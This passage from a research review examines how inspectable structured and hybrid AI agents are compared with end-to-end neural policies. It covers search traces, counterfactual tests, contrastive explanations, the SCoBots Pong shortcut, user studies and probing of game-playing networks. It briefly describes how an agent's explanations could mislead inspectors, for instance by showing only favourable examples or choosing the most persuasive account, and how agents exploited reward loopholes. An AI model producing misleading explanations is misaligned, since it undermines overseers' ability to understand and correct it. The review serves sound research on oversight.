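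Comparing every plan soon becomes impractical, since ten possible actions at each step give a million six-step plans. Some planners skip most of them using estimates that provably never rule out the best plan, and their choices still depend only on the model and the goal. Others stop early. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) points out that planners commonly return one of several valid plans, which may not be the best. Such a planner's choice depends partly on the order in which it searched, which the world model doesn't record.

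### Search guided by a learned estimate

Go has too many possible games for a program to compare them all, so AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players, combined a tree search with neural networks. The search tried out moves and replies, while the networks estimated which moves were worth trying and which positions were good. An inspector could have read a record of every sequence of positions the search examined. But the networks' estimates came from training on a huge number of games, and nobody could trace one estimate back to particular games. The record would therefore have left out much of what made AlphaGo strong.

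MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own model of each game. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule by which it decides where to search next. At each point, it looks at the move with the highest score:

score = average value so far + c × priority × √(looks at all moves) ÷ (1 + looks at this move)

The average value comes from the positions the search has reached through that move. The priority is a network's estimate, made before any search, of how promising the move is. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. After the search, the program tends to play the move it has looked at most often.

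An invented example shows how much the priorities matter. A program has two moves, A and B, and time for 12 looks. Values run from 0, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Every look at A gives 0.5. The first look at B also gives 0.5, but every later look would give 1. The network gives A a priority of 0.9 and B 0.1.

After one look at each move, A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 1.30, and B scores about 0.59, so the search looks at A again. A's score falls with each look, but B would not catch up until A had had 17 looks, so the program spends its ten remaining looks on A and never finds the win. With equal priorities, it finds the win by the fourth look.

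| Priority of A | Priority of B | Looks at A | Looks at B | Likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | B |

In the first search, the two moves had the same average value throughout, so the priorities alone determined where the program searched. The search trace would be accurate and could list the priorities, but it would not show why the network gave B a priority of only 0.1.

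A search can also produce examples that look like reasons. If a user asks why the network rates a position highly, a program could find a few continuations that end well and show only those. The user might find them convincing, even though the network would have given the same rating without them.

The search contributes more to choices in some tasks than in others. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, restricted MuZero's search in various ways on eight tasks. A version that looked only one step ahead during training, and acted without search, reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's performance. Using deeper search only to produce better training targets raised this to 68.5%. Search helped most during training. According to He and colleagues' summary of the findings, the trained program did about as well in most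 of the tasks when it acted on its priorities without searching. In such a task, the search tree may record a choice that the network would have made anyway.

Other tasks depend more on search. He and colleagues found that search substantially improved scores in two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. In Go, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero could make good use of searches up to 100 times longer than those in its training. In Atari games, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per decision. An inspector can check a particular agent by comparing the move it chose after the search with the move the priorities alone would have selected.

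### A language model that may consult the world model

In many recent agents, a language model makes the final choice and can consult a memory or a world model first. The world model's predictions are only part of the language model's input, so it may not act on them even if it wrote the world model. A recalled memory may also have no influence on what it does. OPINE-World, which plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, avoids this problem by giving its world-model program to a planner.

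In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered nine vision-language models a simulator. In four tasks, including a grid game and robot manipulation, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. The models could try an action in the copy before taking it in the actual task.

GPT-5 used the simulator at least once in 21% of cases, and its average success rate rose from 47% without the simulator to 48% with it. Llama-4-Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of cases, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. When the researchers told the models to simulate actions before taking them, average success fell on every task. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may use simulators better.

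Requiring an agent to call the simulator guarantees only that a prediction appears in the trace. The agent can still reject the prediction and keep its first guess, and Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues found that some did. Others kept simulating without settling on a plan, and more calls tended to go with lower success. Many simulations in a log are therefore poor evidence that the agent planned carefully.

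A counterfactual test can show whether a prediction affects the agent's choice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trapped in a room can break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. The simulator predicts that the door will hold and the vent leads out, so the agent takes the vent. An inspector could swap the two predictions, change nothing else and run the agent again. If it still takes the vent, the simulation did not determine its choice, even if the agent's written reasoning cites it.

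Designers can also enforce a structure from outside the language model. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes agents that follow a graph of goals and prerequisites. In the game Minecraft, for example, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. In the loosest version, software adds the relevant part of the graph to the model's prompt as advice. In the strictest version, a program checks each proposed action and rejects any whose prerequisites haven't been met. An inspector of the strictest version knows that every accepted action passed the check, but not why the model preferred one permitted action to another.

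The graph clearly affects behaviour. With the Llama 3.2-Vision model, the agent succeeded in 66.1% of runs on the hardest Minecraft tasks, while the methods compared with it never succeeded. This is strong evidence about overall performance, but it does not show that the graph determined any particular action.

Even the strict check depends on the language model's judgement of which prerequisites are in place. If the model wrongly marks the pickaxe as obtained, the trace will still show an orderly path through the graph. Leung and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure during operation. They recommend requiring evidence from the environment, which here could be an inventory that contains the pickaxe. They also suggest that when part of a graph proves wrong, the agent could set it aside and let the model reason freely about that subtask. This may allow the agent to complete the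 task, but it also lets decisions bypass the graph, so the trace needs to mark each step where this happens.

### How to find a bypass

The easiest bypass to spot is a direct link around the symbolic layer. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (Kiruluta, 2025) proposes a system in which a decision tree applies explicit rules and a language model handles open-ended reasoning. An orchestrator combines their outputs and logs every step, which Kiruluta says gives a full causal trace. But the orchestrator sends the same input to both the tree and the language model. In a hospital, the tree might rate a patient as low-risk while the language model recommends admission from the same record. The log would contain both outputs but would not show which parts of the record influenced the language model. The orchestrator also settles such conflicts, and in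 one version it is itself a trained network.

A wiring diagram shows links like this one, but not how much they affect the decision. An inspector can measure that with two tests. The first is to keep the input fixed, change the tree's output and see whether the final decision changes with it. The second is to change the input while keeping every symbol the same. If the decision changes, information is bypassing the symbols. Semantic HELM would probably fail the second test, because its policy receives the current image as well as its memory.

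Parts that are trained together can adapt to each other in ways that a diagram of their connections doesn't show. MuZero's training adjusts all its networks at once. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and which moves the search should prioritise, but not what the next screen will look like, so its internal states need not correspond to anything outside the program. Jinke He and colleagues tested the model by having it predict the rewards from different ways of playing. Its predictions became less accurate as the play departed further from what MuZero had done in training. In normal use, the move priorities partly hide this weakness by steering the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. A model that works well in play could therefore give an inspector poor predictions of what would happen after an unusual move.

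In a hybrid agent, joint training can also produce the concept leakage described earlier. An inspector can check for this by replacing one part with a separately trained part that follows the same definitions. If the replacement is equally accurate but the agent performs much worse, the original parts probably relied on something beyond those definitions.

Learned priorities are the hardest bypass to notice because they determine which options the engine examines, so they can change a decision without changing any prediction. A trace should therefore list the options the engine skipped as well as those it compared. An inspector can set all the priorities equal, allow a longer search or force the engine to examine a skipped option. In the example with two moves, forcing the engine to examine B once more would have revealed the win.

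These tests cover only the cases an inspector tries. A link may have no effect in a hundred ordinary situations and still determine the choice in an unusual one, so removing a direct link is safer than testing it and finding no effect.

### Answering "why this and not that?"

Even without a bypass, the trace of a large search is too long to read, but people rarely want all of it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites Hilton's point that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it didn't take another route, and the answer may be that the other routes take longer. An explanation that compares the choice with a particular alternative is called contrastive.

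Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action. Their system answers by planning again. In one example, two robots move pallets around a warehouse, and the user asks why the robot Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5:

1. The system turns the question into a constraint, in this case that Jerry may not drive from shelf 4 to shelf 5.
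2. It adds the constraint to the world model and runs the planner again.
3. The user compares the new plan with the original and can add more constraints.

Jerry has to take a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6. The route through shelves 4 and 5 takes 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 units of time, while the route through shelves 2 and 1 takes 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. This one-line comparison answers the question, however many plans the original search considered. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends this kind of tool to "hybrid" planning problems, which mix separate actions with continuous change.

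An answer of this kind is faithful to the world model, but Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain the planning process. It also gives the real reason for the choice if the planner always finds the best plan. If the planner stops early, the new plan may be better than the original. The user has then found a poor choice whose explanation lies in the search. The user and the planner also need a shared vocabulary, so nobody can ask about wet floors if the model has no symbol for them.

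An agent doesn't need to plan again to explain a choice if its records already contain the reasons for rejecting the alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose actions from a tree of goals and plans. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office, which ruled out the coffee there, and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation includes only two of these parts, that its own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it.

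The method drops whatever does not help explain the choice between the two cards. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten parts. But the method depends on identifying the alternative the user has in mind. For a robot making pancakes, it compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing, so the explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what the user wanted to know.

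The beliefs in these explanations are conditions from the agent's own plans, so they are faithful if the agent runs those plans. The preferences are less certain because the basic method infers them from the agent's choice. If both cards were available and the agent took its own, the explanation is that it valued its own card more. The explanation would be the same if a learned network had picked the card for some other reason.

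### When the user has a different world model

A correct explanation can still fail if the user has wrong beliefs about how the agent works. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat an explanation as a correction to the user's model of the agent. Their example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the tucking rule would think that step was unnecessary.

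The method, model reconciliation, starts with the robot's model, the user's model and the plan. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one available:

cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

Here it is enough to change one thing in the user's model by adding that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered body, the plan may look wrong again. They will expect a separate crouching step, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body. A more robust explanation is that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking the arm lowers it. After that, no other correction from the robot's model can make the plan look wrong.

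Both kinds of explanation can be much shorter than a full list of differences. On four block-stacking problems, the user's model differed from the planner's in ten ways. The shortest explanations needed two or three changes, and the robust ones needed three to five. But finding them can be slow. With ten differences, the search for the shortest explanation took between 48 seconds and almost two hours, depending on the problem.

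Each correction matches the planner's model because Chakraborti and colleagues allow only changes that bring the user's model closer to it. They note that without this rule, a system could give false explanations that make its plan look optimal. Even with the rule, the explanation reflects the actual reason for the decision only if the planner chose the plan because it was the best one in its model.

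*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations can be equally short and that users do not value them equally. A designer could therefore choose the most persuasive one without including anything false. The method also requires a model of what the user believes. In these experiments, the researchers made this model by deleting parts of the planner's model, but a real system would have to estimate it.

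### Symbolic explanations for opaque agents

People can explain an agent in symbols even if it has no symbolic world model. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) generate contrastive explanations for an agent whose model may be a neural network or a simulator. The user supplies concepts, such as "skull on the left", with examples of each. A classifier for each concept learns to detect it in the agent's states.

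In Montezuma's Revenge, a user might ask why the agent jumps over a skull instead of walking left through it. Walking left fails in the agent's model. The system first lists every concept that is absent at the moment of failure, such as "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". It then samples nearby states in which walking left succeeds. If the player succeeds in walking left without being on a ladder, the ladder cannot be a requirement, so the system removes it. It rules out the key in the same way. "No skull on the left" remains, and the system reports it as the missing condition.

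If an alternative would work but cost more, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. In a modified version of the game, the player can attack the skull, but this costs at least 500 when a skull is on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The system calculates the probability that each concept is a real requirement and updates it with every sample, because the classifiers make mistakes and one contrary example isn't enough to reject a concept. In the experiments, it found the correct requirement every time, but in one case with a probability of only 0.51. That concept was true in most states, so finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence that the action required it. If no concept survives, the system reports that the user's vocabulary is insufficient, which is better than giving a plausible answer from a list that lacks the right concept.

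These explanations can accurately describe what the agent's model predicts near the states in question and still not explain the decision. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions according to its model, but a trained policy may have jumped as a learned response, without evaluating the walk to the left. An inspector with access to the simulator could remove the skull and run the agent again. If it still jumps at the same place, the skull doesn't explain why it jumped, only why walking would have failed.

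## What happened when people inspected structured agents?

A counterfactual test can expose a fault only if someone thinks to run it. In the clearest published case, researchers read a game-playing agent's decision tree, saw that it relied on the wrong object, and confirmed this by changing the game. Experiments with outside participants have been less encouraging, because people often approve faulty rules even when they can read them easily.

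### SCoBots and the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari-playing agents called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects with properties such as class and position.
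2. A relation extractor applies fixed functions, such as distance and speed, to those objects.
3. A decision tree compares the resulting numbers with thresholds, one after another, until it reaches an action.

In Skiing, for example, the tree steers right when the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Neural networks are easier than trees to train by reward, so the researchers first trained a small network, with two layers of 64 units, on the relations. An algorithm called VIPER then copied the network's choices into a tree.

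The researchers trained agents on nine games, using three random seeds and 20 million frames. SCoBots scored about as well as or better than deep agents that saw only pixels. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and the deep agents 16.4.

The Pong tree nevertheless looked wrong, because it chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the enemy, the game's own player, follows the ball with a small delay. The correlation between the heights of the enemy and the ball was 0.996, so an agent that followed the enemy was nearly always in the right place. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the enemy's paddle a more reliable signal.

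To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible while letting it play as usual. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7. The researchers then removed the enemy from the SCoBots' list of objects. The resulting agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the enemy was hidden. In another remedy, the researchers kept the enemy on the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. These agents did not rely on the enemy either.

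The deep agents had the same fault, but their explanations did not reveal it. The researchers had made importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player would also watch, but they could not show how the agent used the enemy's paddle. The tree showed the exact relation, so the researchers knew what to test and what to remove.

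Earlier work had come close to finding the fault that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown, and had done so without a readable policy. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared Pong agents trained against two opponents. One always tracked the ball, while the other moved at random whenever the ball was moving away from it. Agents trained against the first seemed to generalise poorly, and the paper suggested they were using the opponent's paddle as a clue to the ball's position. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) also noted that the Atari enemy follows the ball, with a correlation of 0.84 in ten random games.

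Unlike a full hybrid agent, a SCoBot has no associative memory or symbolic world model, so its tree shows which relation triggered a move but not what the agent expected to happen next. SCoBots got object positions from OCAtari, which reads them from the game's memory. The researchers partly tested whether the agents needed accurate, complete object data by adding errors to the positions and hiding 5% of the objects. Neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

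Only the researchers who designed the agents read the trees, and even they sometimes misjudged which features mattered. In Boxing, agents limited to the features that the researchers considered important scored 69.0, while agents with all the features scored 97.1.

### Later tests of SCoBots and the Pong fault

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with an extractor that learns to find objects on screen without labels, and the tree with a set of if-then rules that vote on the action. For each game, the table gives average scores from the setup in which the complete readable agent did best.

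| Source of objects | What chooses the action | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules copied from the network | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned extractor | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned extractor | Rules copied from the network | 14.4 | 51.8 |

A deep agent that took only pixels as input scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. The readable agent came close to that score in Pong, but the extractor's errors greatly lowered its score in Boxing.

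The Pong result was also limited to one of the four combinations of network size and feature list that Grandien and colleagues tried. In the other three, the complete readable agent scored between −7.6 and −3.2. In one of these, the neural network scored 16.8 with the learned extractor while the rules copied from it scored −7.6, so anyone reading the rules to understand the network would have been studying a much worse player. The extractor did worst in Skiing, where it labelled many trees as the player. The researchers used Skiing only to test the extractor, because training an agent to play it requires additional techniques.

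Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) report exact scores for the Pong fault in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They trained neural networks with the same learning method but different inputs. One network received ordinary pixels, and another received a list of object properties. Others received images with the background blacked out and only the objects visible, either in full detail or as plain white boxes. In the idle-enemy version of the game, the enemy returns the ball and then stays still until the player hits it.

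| Input | Ordinary Pong | Idle enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21.00 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| List of object properties | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |
| Objects in full detail, background removed | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Objects as white boxes | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |

All four agents played ordinary Pong perfectly, so those scores didn't reveal any fault. The agent with named objects did worst against the idle enemy, losing every point. A list of objects can make a fault like this easier to see, but it doesn't prevent it.

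Removing the background almost eliminated the fault, although nobody told the agent to ignore the enemy. Blüml and colleagues conclude that this repair does not require symbols. They think it works because image-processing networks favour things that are close together, and the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle. But the method did not help in a version of the game River Raid with a straightened river, where agents that saw no background scored less than 3,000, compared with 6,689 for the agent that saw every pixel.

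Delfosse and Kersting worked on both follow-ups, so neither is an independent replication. Other researchers can now easily repeat the idle-enemy test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes it in a collection of modified Atari games, and *JAXtari* (2026) has it as a built-in option.

### Four outcomes that user studies measure

Studies with outside participants can measure whether people can predict what an agent will do, find its faults and repair them, and whether they feel they understand it. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another.

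Some studies measure more than one outcome, such as whether people feel they understand an agent and whether they can predict what it will do. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) measures both, using explanations for two simulated search-and-rescue agents. Participants judge whether an explanation is reasonable and helpful, and predict what the agent will do next.

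*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests whether people can find a fault. Its simulated driver behaves normally until it is in a certain lane and above another car, when it starts trying to hit other cars. Participants have to work out what triggers the change. In a test of repair, they would also have to change the driver so that it no longer does this, then check it in new traffic.

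People's ratings are a poor substitute for the other three measures. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave 20 people two kinds of summary of how several agents divide up their tasks. One was a set of flowcharts, each showing a single agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The other also showed how the agents coordinate. People answered coordination questions better with the second kind, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The paper suggests this was because flowcharts were more familiar. The flowcharts may also have misled people, because agents working together may not follow the sequences that are most likely for each agent alone.

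### Predicting what a model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. They used a linear formula that predicts New York apartment prices from either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula and its numbers, while others saw only the predictions. The formula is much simpler than an agent, but it let the researchers change how readable it was while keeping its predictions nearly the same.

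In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. A hybrid agent's trace could contain far more than eight numbers.

Being better able to predict the model's output didn't lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, participants made larger errors than the model did, so following it more closely would have helped them. But those who saw the two-feature model's formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions.

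People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied a neural network that plays Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree, then asked 50 people to work out which action the tree would choose. The tree's 16 features come from a neural network and have numbers instead of names. On one path, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree picks action 7. A person can follow this path without knowing what any of these features represents. The test measured what Lipton calls simulatability, and it had no comparison group.

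Someone who can predict a readable copy of an agent may still fail to predict the agent itself. Qian, Guo and Zhao made two readable copies of a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the network's total reward. A simpler statistical model agreed in 73.0% of situations and earned 198.4% of the network's reward. A few different actions at critical moments can change the whole landing, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a copy behaves like the original.

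### Finding faults by reading

The apartment formula had a deliberate flaw. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not, though they might have been expected to notice the problem more often. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

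The difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

The researchers, however, had found the fault by reading the formula. They saw that it gave bathrooms a large value and chose the test apartments accordingly. Their participants had the same information but were trying to price one apartment after another, not looking for cases where the formula would fail. A readable model may therefore help an auditor search for faults but distract someone using it to make decisions.

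Rules about behaviour over time are closer to what a hybrid agent contains. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check rules written in signal temporal logic, which specifies what must be true during set periods. For example, a rule might require a robot to stay away from every opponent from step 0 to step 20. The researchers also examined 25 papers that called temporal logic readable or transparent, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

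The 62 participants judged plans for a grid version of capture the flag, in which the blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Each participant saw 30 pairs of maps and specifications and decided, for each pair, whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. About half the specifications were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, so answering "valid" every time would have been slightly more accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formulas, English text and decision trees, although participants preferred the text. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

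Participants mostly made the more dangerous mistake, which was to approve a specification that allowed blue to lose. They were wrong about these specifications more often than right, though they usually recognised valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and then stop. In an invented example, a specification requires blue to avoid all red players and reach the flag within 20 steps. Many plans that satisfy it win, but a plan that reaches the flag and never brings it home also satisfies it. A reader who imagines only a winning plan will approve the specification.

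In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy by having them work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game, with only two possible answers. Two groups had to draw routes that obeyed a specification before answering, and one of these groups learned immediately if a route broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
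|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification. Even correct routes could mislead participants, because they had to supply three winning routes to answer "valid", and those routes could not rule out a losing one.

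One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could produce such cases automatically and show them to the reader. This resembles the search for a rival program in the gate example.

The participants in both studies were mostly inexperienced and had a single session to learn an unfamiliar game. Real inspectors would have more training and could run the rules as well as read them. A program could also have checked the answers, because "winning" has an exact definition. People are harder to replace with a program when nobody has written down exactly what the agent should do, but they will also find it hardest to know what to look for in those cases.

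### Repairing an agent

The best evidence on repair comes from designers working on their own systems. As well as fixing the Pong fault, Delfosse and colleagues repaired agents that were pursuing the wrong goal in the game Kangaroo. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents learned to stay there and punch. They added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the new agents completed the level.

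This reward was easy to write because the objects had names, so the code could refer directly to the player and its position. An end-to-end agent could learn from the same reward, but someone would first need to extract the positions from the game.

In Skiing, the researchers understood the original problem but did not predict that their first fix would cause a new one. The game gives the reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of a run, so agents struggled to learn what they had done right. The researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. With the final rewards, the agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human player.

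### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compared a full hybrid agent with an end-to-end neural policy of equal skill. The SCoBots study came closest, since its two kinds of Pong agent played about equally well and shared a fault. But the designers inspected both kinds themselves, and the structured one had neither a memory nor a world model.

Studies of explanations often do not compare different kinds of agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 received none. Such a trial can test whether explanations help people identify the cause of a failure, but not which kind of agent is easier to inspect.

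The apartment experiments suggest how to make the missing comparison. Researchers could match a hybrid agent and a neural policy for skill, plant the same faults in both and randomly assign inspectors to one or the other. They would need to count false alarms as well as faults found, and test every repair in situations the inspectors had not seen. The inspectors of the neural policy would also need the best available tools for studying networks, because the importance maps in the Pong study were a weak baseline.

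## How well can end-to-end neural policies be inspected instead?

The importance maps in the Pong study showed which parts of the screen affected a network's output. Researchers can also examine and change a network's activations, the many intermediate numbers it computes for each input. Software can record all of them, so an end-to-end neural policy can produce a more complete log of a decision than a hybrid agent does, but that log is hard to read.

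### Why the log is hard to read

A network's activations, like its weights, are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. One activation may help represent several unrelated facts. Several activations may also carry the same fact, so an inspector who finds one place where the network represents it cannot assume that it is the only place.

End-to-end networks also have no marked boundaries between memory, prediction and choice, so an inspector cannot isolate one part and read it as the world model. For example, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, the activations that store the planned moves also behave somewhat like scores for choosing between routes.

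Three methods make an end-to-end neural policy partly inspectable. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a fact from the network's activations, which tests whether they contain that information. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another to see whether the network's choice depends on them. Steering changes activations to push the network towards a certain behaviour.

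### Patching and steering a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used both patching and steering in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, an early study of a game-playing network. The network had 3.5 million parameters and was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

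The researchers first looked for patterns in the network's behaviour alone. In about 5,000 mazes, they looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the network tended to go for cheese that looked close even when the path to it was long.

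They then looked inside. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. To find out whether the network used these channels, the researchers patched them:

1. They ran the network on one maze and recorded the 11 channels.
2. They ran it on a second maze but replaced those channels with the recorded values.
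3. They checked whether the network's most probable action changed at the square where the routes split.

The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The gap shows that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese. The channels also carry some other information, since otherwise the action should not have changed when the cheese was in the same place.

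To steer the network, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze as if the cheese were there. In small mazes without cheese, it gave each step towards the chosen square an average probability of 0.647, or 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have also tracked cheese in ways they had not found.

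The researchers subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during play made the network much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it did not make the network more likely to do so, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Probing a Sokoban network for plans

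In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a separate world model. The network repeats its computation three times before each move and solves more puzzles when given extra time. This suggests that it plans, but learned habits could produce the same behaviour.

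The researchers used probes to look for plans directly:

1. They chose facts that a planner would need. One was the direction in which the next box to leave a given square will move, with "never" as a fifth possible answer.
2. They recorded 3,000 games and worked out the true answers, which are known only once a game is over.
3. They trained a probe to predict the answer for a square from the network's 32 activations at that square.
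4. They tested the probe on 1,000 new games.

The probe computes one score per answer by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. With 32 activations and 5 answers, it has only 160 weights. A large probe might learn to solve the puzzle itself, and then its success would not be evidence about the network. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board alone. These did far worse, so the network must have worked out the answers and stored them in a form that was easy to read.

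When the researchers drew the probe's predictions for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting.

A successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with weights from untrained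 probes.

| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The comparison was necessary because even meaningless changes diverted the player in about 30% of cases. The much higher rates for trained probes are strong evidence that the network acts on the plans. But the decoded plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow, and the account of how the network searches was based on looking at examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and a second type of network, but left open whether networks in general learn to plan.

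### Reading the plan without a probe

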